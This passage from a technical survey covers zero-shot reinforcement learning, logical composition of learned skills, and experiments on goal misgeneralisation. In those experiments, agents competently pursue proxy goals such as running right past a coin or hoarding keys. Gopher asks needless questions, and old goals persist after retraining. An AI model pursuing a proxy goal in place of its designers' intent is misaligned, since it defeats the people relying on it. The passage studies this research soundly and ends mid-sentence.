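A natural way to judge a zero-shot agent is to compare it with an agent trained only for the task being tested. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) made this comparison on 13 tasks in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*. In one task, a point had to reach goals in a maze. In the others, a simulated two-legged walker, cheetah or four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run, jump or flip. All the agents learned from the same logs. The single-task agents, which used a standard algorithm called TD3, also saw the reward for every logged step. The zero-shot agents saw no rewards until the test, when they received 10,000 states with their rewards or, in the maze, the goal itself.

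Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the single-task score, and 85% with logs from an exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states. The best version of successor features reached 74%. Most of the other versions did well in some environments and badly in others, depending on their features. In the maze, for example, map coordinates make poor features because a weighted sum of two coordinates always peaks at the edge of the map, so it can't single out a goal in the middle.

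### The humanoid

These bodies are fairly simple. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used a simulated humanoid that has 69 control signals and falls over easily. ("Behavioural foundation model" is a common name for a large zero-shot agent.) Undirected exploration rarely produces useful movement in such a body, so they let a forward-backward agent practise in the simulator with an added training term that favours movements resembling 29 hours of recorded human motion.

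| Test | Agents trained for the single task | Zero-shot agent, 25 million parameters | Zero-shot agent, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward functions | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Success in reaching 50 poses | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Success in following 990 new motions | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On average across tasks, the smaller agent earned 61% of the single-task return and the larger one earned 72%. The smaller agent took about 12 seconds to compute a task vector and run an episode. A planner with access to the true simulator earned 18% more reward but took at least half an hour.

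The gap in returns may exaggerate how much the agents differ in doing what people wanted. Fifty people watched clips of the smaller zero-shot agent and the single-task agents, and judged that both solved the reward tasks about equally often. They found the zero-shot agent more human-like in 83% of cases and the single-task agent in 4%. The reward functions specified what to achieve but not how to move, which the zero-shot agent learned from recorded motions. Its training balances the user's reward against resemblance to those recordings, so it doesn't purely maximise that reward. It did poorly on movements along the ground, which are far from anything in the recordings, and it can't navigate or handle objects.

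### Scores in 2026

Tu and colleagues tested five kinds of representation on nine OGBench tasks, where a four-legged robot crosses mazes or an arm manipulates objects. The best average success was 45.3% with exact measurements of the agent's state and 39.8% with images. Both results came from TD-JEPA, a representation trained to predict its own future values, combined with an improved way of fitting the task vector. Success varied widely between tasks. With exact measurements, the best combination crossed a medium-sized maze 89% of the time, but no combination exceeded 26% on tasks with two cubes.

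All nine tasks amount to reaching a goal, so Tu and colleagues could compare a zero-shot agent, which receives a reward function, with a goal-conditioned agent, which receives the goal itself. Using the same representation, the zero-shot agent averaged 39.1% and the goal-conditioned agent 37.7%. The zero-shot agent did better in several mazes and worse at some manipulation tasks. The difficulty of the tasks therefore seems to explain more of the remaining failures than the zero-shot format does.

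### Small or narrow data

The optimality theorem for forward-backward representations makes several assumptions that fail in real applications. One is that the data covers everywhere the agent can go, which is needed for the factorisation to be exact. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents without this coverage by cutting the usual logs to 100,000 steps. As the logs became smaller and less varied, the agent predicted higher returns, while its actual returns were low. This happens because training repeatedly uses the action that the network rates highest in the next state. If the network overestimates an action that never occurs in the logs, nothing in the data corrects it.

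Jeen demonstrated this in a maze by deleting every leftward action from the logs. The remaining data still contained everything the agent needed to reach two goals, but the agent overvalued the missing actions and reached neither. It reached both when trained with pessimistic value learning for all task vectors at once.

On the small logs, the repair raised the typical score from 99 to 148, out of a maximum of about 1,000. That is still low, but it is about 20% higher than the score of a similarly cautious single-task method that had access to the rewards. With the full logs, the repair did not lower scores. When the logs covered only one skill, the original agent reached 10% of the single-task score, and the repaired agent scored several times higher than the original but still below the single-task method. These scores are the only evidence for the repair, and Jeen gives no bound on how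 much return an agent loses when data are missing.

### Noisy and missing observations

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state. Jeen added noise to the observations of the three simulated bodies, or blanked each observation with 20% probability. In five of these six cases, the agent scored less than half of what it did with clear observations.

To find the cause, Jeen corrupted the inputs to one part of the agent at a time. When the forward network and the policy received noisy observations, the agent misjudged its current state. When only the backward network received them, the agent judged its state correctly but computed the wrong task vector. Jeen calls these errors state misidentification and task misidentification, and each lowered returns.

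The repair gives each network a memory that summarises the last 32 steps. It brought the four-legged robot close to its score with clear observations. It also beat the simpler fix of showing the agent its four latest observations and actions, except on the walker, where the two did about equally well. In principle, a good enough memory can recover the hidden state, but Jeen does not prove how closely the trained memory does so. The choice of memory network matters a lot, as training collapsed when Jeen put newer designs, such as transformers, in both the forward and backward networks.

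### Changed dynamics

A third assumption is that the transitions stay the same. Jeen trained agents on three bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. At the usual values, which lie between these, an agent without memory matched one trained directly on those values in two of the three bodies. At twice the usual values, it fell short in all three, and memory helped most there.

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) explain why training on more environments doesn't solve the problem by itself. They mixed training logs from grid worlds with doors in different places. From the same cell, the way to the goal may lead left in one layout and right in another. A forward-backward agent that cannot tell the layouts apart averages its predicted visits over all of them, and the resulting policy may not suit any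 of them, even though they were all in its training data.

Their fix, Belief-FB, needs a short, reward-free recording of exploration in the new environment. A transformer condenses the recording into a vector that describes the dynamics, which the forward network takes as an extra input. A further version, Rotation-FB, also trains on task vectors close to the dynamics vector, so that policies for different environments interfere less. In test environments that included unseen layouts and wind directions, the two methods earned up to twice the return of earlier ones. A cleaning robot using either method would have to explore a new building briefly before starting work.

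This repair does come with a bound. The expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

3R/(1 − γ) × (ε_k + Δ),

where R is the largest reward, ε_k is the worst factorisation error when the agent has to cover k training environments, and Δ is the error due to limited data. Adding environments can never reduce ε_k, though it may reduce Δ. Rotation-FB tightens the bound by replacing k with the size of the largest group of similar environments.

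The main assumption is that test episodes start with states and actions that the training data cover. This doesn't limit how different the new transitions are, so the error terms have to include their effect, and a designer can't measure those terms before deployment. The bound explains why separating the environments should help, but it doesn't guarantee performance in a particular new environment.

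### A task vector that misses the rewarding states

Even a well-trained agent in a familiar environment needs the right task vector. The usual least-squares fit can assign too little reward to the few valuable states. Tu and colleagues' adjusted fit reduces this error.

More features can express more reward functions, so adding features might solve the problem. Tu and colleagues tested this in a medium-sized maze with a fixed number of scored states. The table shows the success rates.

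| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| Adjusted fit | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The adjustment takes about a second and changes neither the features nor the policies. So with 500 features, the agent already had policies that could reach the goal in about 80% of attempts, but least squares usually selected different ones.

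The gains were smaller but consistent on tasks with rewards spread over many states. Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid improved on 42 of its 45 reward functions. These scores are the evidence for the adjustment, because the adjustment doesn't directly minimise the bound that Tu and colleagues prove.

### Training on the wrong tasks

The theorem assumes that the agent has learned the best policy for every task vector. In practice, training samples a limited number of vectors, usually at random from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) that the agent learns very little from most of these tasks. The agent's body can produce only certain combinations of features, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to all of them. Every policy then earns about the same reward, so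 the agent can't tell good policies from bad ones.

They prove that if task vectors have length 1, the average variance in return between policies is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λs measure how much achievable behaviour varies in each of the d directions. In an invented example where they sum to 10, the variance is 0.2 with 50 dimensions and 0.01 with 1,000.

The formula alone doesn't show that training will fail, because multiplying all rewards by a constant would restore the variance. Many implementations use task vectors of length √d, which cancels the division by d. Whether training fails depends on the size of the differences relative to errors in training, and the evidence on that is experimental.

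Bendib and colleagues took random stretches from the logs, added up the features along each one, and used the resulting directions as training tasks. This raised scores by an average of 20% and gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or more dimensions, agents trained on random tasks almost completely failed with the cheetah and the walker, while those trained with the new method still performed well. Mixing in random tasks generally made the new method perform worse.

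There is no guarantee of how well the improved agents will do on new tasks. The method also favours behaviour that is common in the logs. If the cleaning robot could climb a ramp but rarely did so in the logs, few of its training tasks would involve ramps.

### Rewards that the agent has to find

All these tests hand the agent a set of scored states, as the theorem requires. Sometimes nobody can score a state in advance, for instance when the reward is a customer's reaction. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the agent look for the reward by trying out its own policies. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

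1. It estimates the task vector from the rewards seen so far.
2. For many candidate vectors, it predicts which features the corresponding policy would visit.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest sum of estimated return and a bonus for visiting features whose reward is still uncertain.
4. The agent takes one action under that policy and observes the reward.

In a grid of 81 cells with noisy rewards, the agent followed the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps. Bagot and colleagues bound its total regret by a sum of the uncertainties it encounters, but they don't establish how fast that sum grows, and they set the size of the bonus by hand. The bound therefore doesn't yet guarantee quick success. The grid is also a far simpler task than controlling a humanoid.

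A more basic limit is that the agent explores only distinctions its features can express. When its features recorded only which block of cells the agent was in, it had no reason to visit the block's far corners. Similarly, a cleaning robot without a feature for wet floors would have no reason to test whether its customer minds them.

### An explicit goal that can still be wrong

Because the user supplies the reward at test time, a zero-shot agent doesn't have to guess its goal from what earned reward in training. But its task vector can still represent the wrong reward function, which the agent may then pursue competently. The maze results with 500 features come close to an example, since the agent could usually reach the goal but the fitted vector represented a different task. Task misidentification is similar, because the agent's observations and skills are unimpaired. Both experiments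 scored only the intended reward, so they don't show how competently the agents pursued the wrong one.

The outcome resembles goal misgeneralisation, but an engineer can inspect the mistaken reward before the agent acts. The engineer can calculate the reward that the agent will assign to any state by multiplying the state's features by the task weights. For the cleaning robot that weighs "in room five" and "in a lit room" equally, the engineer could do this for every state in the unscored logs. If the robot had once entered room six with the lamp on, that state's reward of ½ would reveal the mistake. If no other room was ever lit in the logs, and room five was never dark, every calculated reward would be correct, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

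## Composing learned skills with logic

Logical composition lets an engineer state a new goal explicitly as a combination of goals the agent has already learned, rather than score sample states and rely on a fitted task vector to generalise to the others. For example, an agent that can collect blue objects and can collect squares should be able to collect blue objects that are not squares without further training or scored examples.

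*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) proves that this works exactly under certain assumptions. In the paper's setting, an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, for instance by picking up an object, and tasks differ only in which terminal states give a reward.

### Extended value functions

An ordinary value function for "collect blue objects" reflects only the best available blue object, which is usually the nearest. If that is a blue square, the values don't show how to reach a blue circle farther away. Combining them with the values for "collect squares" can't recover that information.

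Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), which gives the return from taking action a in state s and then heading for terminal state g. Ending in any other terminal state incurs a penalty so large that going to g is always better, however many steps it takes. A goal-conditioned agent also learns how to reach every goal, but Q̄ includes the current task's reward for reaching each one.

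The logical operations then become arithmetic on these values:

- **A or B:** take the larger of Q̄_A and Q̄_B.
- **A and B:** take the smaller of the two.
- **Not A:** compute Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A, where "all" is the task that rewards every terminal state and "none" the task that rewards no terminal state.

To act, the agent finds the goal and action with the highest composed value, then takes that action. This is a form of generalised policy improvement, with one stored policy per goal.

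### Blue objects that are not squares

In an invented example, each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the final pick-up gives 2 if the object is a goal of the task and 0 otherwise. The table shows the value of the best first move towards each of four objects.

| Object | Steps away | Blue | Square | Not square | Blue and not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beige square | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
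| Blue square | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Purple circle | 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Blue circle | 6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the blue circle, the "all" task gives 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the "none" task gives −0.6. "Not square" therefore has the value 1.4 + (−0.6) − (−0.6) = 1.4. The smaller of this and the value for "blue" is also 1.4. Every other object has a negative value in the last column, so the agent heads for the blue circle, although it is the farthest away.

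Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares, in a video game with two shapes and three colours, using only images of the screen. By combining the value functions learned for these tasks, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, blue and square, or exactly one of the two, without further learning. K base tasks allow up to 2^(2^K) composed tasks, so two base tasks allow up to 16.

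### Why the composed policy is optimal

The proof relies on the penalty for ending in the wrong place. Because of it, the best way to head for g is the same in every task. The rewards along the way are also the same, so two tasks can differ only in the reward r(g) on arrival:

Q̄(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g),

where G is the total reward before arrival. The larger of G + r_A(g) and G + r_B(g) is G plus the larger arrival reward, which is exactly the optimal value for "A or B". The same argument works for "and" and "not". Choosing the best action according to the composed values therefore gives an optimal policy for the composed task.

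The theorem assumes that:

- all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and each action has a predictable result;
- all tasks share the same terminal states;
- rewards differ between tasks only in those terminal states.

If there are also only two possible arrival rewards, the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic. The theorem also requires exact values, which a neural network only approximates.

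Predictable results matter because the extended values treat each goal separately. Suppose a chute drops the agent at random next to either a blue square or a blue circle, and the agent can't avoid picking up whatever is there. The chute is ideal for the task "collect blue objects". But an agent heading for the circle gets the large penalty whenever it lands by the square, and vice versa, so both extended values for the chute are very low, and so is the larger of the two.

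*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that in some environments with random transitions, every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different optimal action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so combining a small number of stored policies can't always be optimal.

In practice, modest randomness often does little harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues relaxed their assumptions in a four-room grid by letting the agent's moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction, and found that the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it. In a larger grid with 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also found returns close to the optimum when slips were rare, but returns fell further short as slips became more frequent. The original method fell further short of the optimum than a simpler version that avoids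 calculating with several approximate value functions.

That simpler version needs only the "all" and "none" value functions. In a deterministic environment with two arrival rewards, the extended value for each goal equals its "all" value if the task wants that goal and its "none" value otherwise. The agent can therefore apply the logic to the sets of wanted goals and look up the corresponding values. It already knows how to reach every object before it is given a formula, so composition only adds the selection of which objects are wanted.

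### Goals that unfold in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that extends "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators for time, such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration means that a robot must visit the coffee machine and then the office, and never bump into a decoration.

"Coffee", "office" and "decoration" are propositions, statements that are true in some states and false in others. A labelling function, which in a real robot would be a detector, returns the propositions that are true in the current state.

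Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, combine LTL with the Boolean task algebra:

1. The agent learns a basic skill for each proposition, such as getting to the coffee machine. It also learns to keep track of any constraints it has violated on the way.
2. A program translates the formula into a finite-state machine, a small diagram of the stages of the task. The coffee task has a stage before coffee, a stage after coffee, and end states for success and failure.
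3. A planner finds the best next step from each stage, using only the diagram.
4. For each stage, the agent composes a skill with Boolean operations, such as "reach coffee and avoid decorations".
5. The agent follows that skill until the detector reports a proposition that moves the machine to another stage.

The resulting policy provably satisfies any satisfiable formula that a finite-state machine can express, provided that transitions are deterministic and the basic skills are optimal. Every condition that moves the machine between stages must also be achievable from every state of the environment. The policy may not take the shortest route, because the planner chooses each stage's skill without considering the next stage.

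Two experiments violated the assumption about achievable conditions. In one, the agent could never leave one of the coffee machines, and it failed whenever it started closer to that machine than to the other. In the other experiment, the planner chose a step that required two propositions to be true at once, which was impossible in that environment, and the agent failed completely. More training on the specific task fixed both problems.

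The proof also doesn't cover approximate skills. In the video game with coloured shapes, composed policies were close to optimal on average. But small errors in each skill sometimes added up to a failure on one of the hardest tasks, which was to collect blue objects that are not squares, then squares that are not blue, and repeat this forever.

### Success rates on unseen formulas

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one network to follow short random sequences of instructions, each specifying what to reach and what to avoid. Given a new formula, the agent uses an automaton to list the sequences that would satisfy it, then follows the one with the highest predicted value. The automaton can also represent endless tasks such as "keep visiting both rooms". The policy takes the later steps as input too, so it can choose a first target that is convenient for reaching the second.

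DeepLTL was tested on 16 complex formulas that it had not seen in training. It succeeded 97–100% of the time in a grid of letters, 90–98% with a simulated robot among coloured zones, and 86–100% in a world of overlapping regions. In the letter grid, training sequences had at most three steps, but the agent completed sequences of 12 targets 98% of the time. In a layout designed to make one of the permitted targets unsafe to approach, DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, while an earlier method that ignores safety when choosing its targets succeeded in 9.2%.

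DeepLTL has a theorem too, but it doesn't certify these results. It says that if a policy exactly maximises a particular reward, its probability of satisfying a formula drawn from a given distribution falls short of the best possible by at most

2 ln(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of times that a policy can reach the automaton's accepting states in runs that nevertheless fail. For γ = 0.99 and O = 5, this is about 10 percentage points. The trained network only approximately maximises its reward, and Jackermeier and Abate used a different reward that favours speed. They acknowledge that even an exact solution for that reward need not have the highest probability of success.

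*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the policy only its current target and treats the things to avoid as hard constraints. The form of the policy's input therefore doesn't depend on the formula's length. The table gives success rates from the paper's tests of GenZ-LTL and three other methods. Each column averages four unseen formulas.

| Method | Letters, simpler | Letters, more complex | Zones, simpler | Zones, more complex |
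|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

GenZ-LTL succeeded on 93–100% of attempts for every formula. On endless tasks, which Guo and colleagues cut off at ten times the training length, it violated the safety condition in 0–7% of runs, compared with 4–39% for DeepLTL. If a target is unreachable, the agent switches to another after a time limit. However, pursuing one target at a time can lead it into a dead end even when the formula is satisfiable.

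Scores from different papers are hard to compare. DeepLTL scored at least 97% on every letter-grid formula in its own paper, but only 81–91% on the four that Guo and colleagues reused. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) therefore rebuilt six methods in a common framework and tested them under the same conditions. Methods that consider the whole task had trouble as the number of propositions grew, while those that coped better considered only the next target and relied on assumptions about the particular environment.

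DeepLTL has to construct the whole automaton and list every path through it, which takes too much computation for complicated formulas. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) build only the parts that the agent reaches, and describe each stage to the policy by the formulas still to be satisfied. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) improve performance when several propositions can be true at once, which they test in an environment based on chess. For all these methods, the evidence of success on unseen formulas is experimental.

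### Missing skills, wrong labels and wrong formulas

Even where the proofs apply, they don't cover new basic skills. An agent that has learned "blue" and "square" has no value function for "fragile" and can't make one by combining the two. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) eases this limit by treating propositions as instances of a general statement with adjustable parameters, so a robot might handle "within one metre of this point" for a new point. An entirely new kind of proposition would still need training. The evidence comes from experiments with robot arms and groups of drones.

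The detector is a more serious problem, because these methods count a run as satisfying a formula if the detector's sequence of labels satisfies it, whatever actually happened. The cleaning robot's detector for "room five" might have learned to recognise the lit lamp instead of the room, so it would output "room five" in any lit room. Given the correct formula, F room five, a robot with perfect skills could then drive to room six and count the task as complete if the lamp there were lit. Engineers can at least test the detector separately, using pictures of lit and unlit rooms.

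Occasional errors also matter, because one wrong label can permanently move the automaton to the wrong stage. A detector that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) drops the assumption of a known labelling function, so the agent also has to learn what the symbols refer to, and the labels it learns can also be wrong in a new environment.

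Finally, the formula may not express what its writer meant. The coffee formula above requires the robot to visit the coffee machine and later the office, but not to carry any coffee. It also sets no deadline and protects nothing except decorations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues hope that readable logical goals will help overcome reward misspecification. A reader can check a short formula more easily than a neural network's weights, but may still not notice a condition that the writer left out.

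## Experiments in which agents competently pursued the wrong goal

An agent trained only by reward has no written formula for its goal that an engineer can check, so the engineer has to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. Behaviour in training may fit several goals equally well. The obvious experiment is to train an agent in an environment where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then change the environment so that they lead to different behaviour, and see which goal the agent pursues.

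*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports four such experiments in modified Procgen games and describes them as the first explicit demonstrations of the problem. The published version, by Langosco and colleagues (2022), adds a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

| Game | Situation in training | Change at test | What the agent did |
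|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the far right | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the far right, usually missing the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a gem | A yellow gem is in a random place | The maze contains a yellow star and a red gem | Went to the yellow star |
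| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents kept their skills in all four games. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it picked up the coin only by accident. It had trained on 100,000 levels, so a shortage of levels did not cause the failure, but every one of those levels had the coin at the end.

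In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent could have learned to look for an object or to head for a place. Koch and colleagues suggest that it learned to head for the place because "keep moving right" is a very simple rule. They expect agents to favour a proxy goal when it is simpler than the intended goal, easier to predict, or rewarded more often along the way.

In the gem maze, the agent could not rely on position, so it had to choose between colour and shape. It almost always followed colour and went to the yellow star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted gems rather than yellow things.

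The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In a hypothetical level with four keys and eight chests, every key is worth collecting. If there are instead eight keys and four chests, half the keys are useless, and collecting them delays the reward. The agent collected surplus keys anyway. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on that instead of opening the remaining chests.

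### A few moved coins

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Agents trained at 2% ran past the coin far less often, though they still sometimes did, and more randomisation reduced the failure further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. An agent trained with the coin always at the end scored nearly the same in testing whether or not the coin was visible, so it collected coins only by accident. When the coin's position varied during training, even just within the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

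These results are encouraging because adding the right kind of variety to training can take little effort. However, the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. Some remedies search automatically for levels that provide this variety, or keep several candidate goals under consideration.

### Shields and needless questions

Two further cases from Shah and colleagues (2022) are now mainly of historical interest, but both show something the moved-coin experiment does not.

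In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents had created this unfamiliar situation themselves by playing well, as nobody had altered the environment. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

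In training, the agents got points for apples and never for shields, so the rewards did contain evidence about the right goal. But always preferring shields worked well enough in short episodes that training did little to correct it. At test the agents still ate some apples, so "collect shields" describes their behaviour only roughly.

The other case involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it first asked what 6 was, even though the prompt stated that the computer gives the answer once it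 knows all the values. Its behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in all ten examples.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. The same is true of the four games.

### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

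To show that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, researchers need a test that a merely confused agent would fail. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent passes if its path is more probable for a reward-maximiser than for a mechanism that follows fixed rules. Each probability is averaged over all the reward functions, or all the rules, that the researcher has listed, and allows for occasional random errors.

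The researchers tried this in a 20 by 20 grid, where the possible goals were to reach particular squares. One path took the shortest route to the goal's former location, and was millions of times more probable for a reward-maximiser. Another wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and the test gave it only a 7% probability of coming from a reward-maximiser. Both results are sensible, but the researchers had constructed the paths by rule to represent each kind of failure, so they had not yet tested trained networks.

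Langosco and colleagues note that the definition needs a list of goals with prior probabilities, which is hard to choose sensibly, and a calculation that quickly becomes infeasible in large environments. The conclusion about CoinRun therefore rests on people watching the agent play. The list of goals must also exclude some, because a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does would fit any behaviour perfectly.

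The definition also requires the agent to earn little reward, but doesn't specify how little. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point this out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and find no reference value in the definition by Shah and colleagues either. They propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, running past a coin does no harm, but a cleaning robot that throws away the papers in room six does harm. The four games show that agents can pursue the wrong goal, but not that they cause harm by doing so.

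Even when an agent's behaviour is clearly goal-directed, its goal can be hard to identify. "Move right" fits the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "reach the end of the level", because when Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor's behaviour and the critic's values thus matched different proxies. Only the actor chooses the actions, so a designer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

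### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young trained agents in many different ways and tested each on the same set of choices, because results from four games and a handful of agents can't show which wrong goals to expect.

Their agents move through random mazes of 8 by 8 cells, which they see as images. In each stage of training, one kind of object is the goal, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step loses 0.1 points. There were 12 possible goals, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of each agent then trained on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. Blue objects were not used as second goals because the network treats red and blue alike. Another 190 agents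 trained under other arrangements, many of which included a distractor, an object that earns no points.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding the colour green, circles and hollow diamonds brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 pairs. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

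Nothing in training determines how an agent trained on red crosses should choose between a green cross and a red circle. Its choices could easily have been a jumble. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Chess ratings use this formula, which requires preferences to be strongly consistent. If an agent prefers A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, it must prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. No scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

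They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

### Whether a coherent preference is a goal

Both definitions of goal misgeneralisation treat a goal as only a description that observers put on behaviour, and Shah and colleagues note that several goals may fit the same behaviour at once. A sceptic may therefore object that an observer can always find some goal that fits after the fact.

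The coherence test partly answers this, because the description could have failed it. The description summarises an agent's choices across 276 pairs with only 24 numbers, which have to predict choices that were not used to fit them. A description that predicts an agent's choices is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy it, whatever goes on inside the network.

The test doesn't show that the agent represents a goal, plans towards it or would find new means of reaching it. A network that turned towards whatever patch of the image most strongly activated its colour and shape detectors could have equally coherent scores. No test required more than walking through an ordinary maze. Most scores were also low, and on average the agents were more likely to let the episode run out than to reach an object, so "pursuit" is too strong a word for much of what the test recorded.

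The test can also miss definite goals. An agent that always ran to the top right corner, like the one trained on cheese, would reach both objects about equally often. Its results would mostly be near-ties, even though its goal would be clear to anyone watching.

Reading the policy itself would be more direct than studying its behaviour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a method for training decision-tree policies small enough for a person to follow. In a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, the agent solved the task consistently, but its rules showed that it had learned something that was enough for that exact layout and not the general goal. Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million weights, so its behaviour is much easier to study than its rules.

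### Shape, colour and the order of training

When Brown and Young averaged the scores over all objects with a given colour or shape, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

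They connect the preference for shape with earlier findings about convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network they used. Yet the agent in the gem maze, which also had a convolutional network, followed colour, so a general rule such as "shape beats colour" can't safely be carried from one set of images to another. Training on a single kind of object doesn't determine which feature the agent will follow. Friedl and colleagues prove this in general for goals that call for the same behaviour in training. Which feature the agent follows seems to depend on the details of the network and the images.

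Agents also kept earlier goals. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across all two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that never trained on them. Retraining an agent on a new goal may therefore add that goal without replacing the old one.

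When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, which limited how much it learned to value the second goal's other features. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red even more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. This is probably because it already went to red things, so it earned good rewards from the start of the second stage and had little left to learn. In some of these cases, reward didn't drop when the goal changed, as it usually did.

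The order of the stages matters when goals share a feature. Crosses often scored much lower when they came in the second stage than in the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

### Predicting goals from the training history

The scores summarise an existing agent, but Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model replaces the network with ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

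In the model, an object's value V is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If a maze contains objects A and B, then

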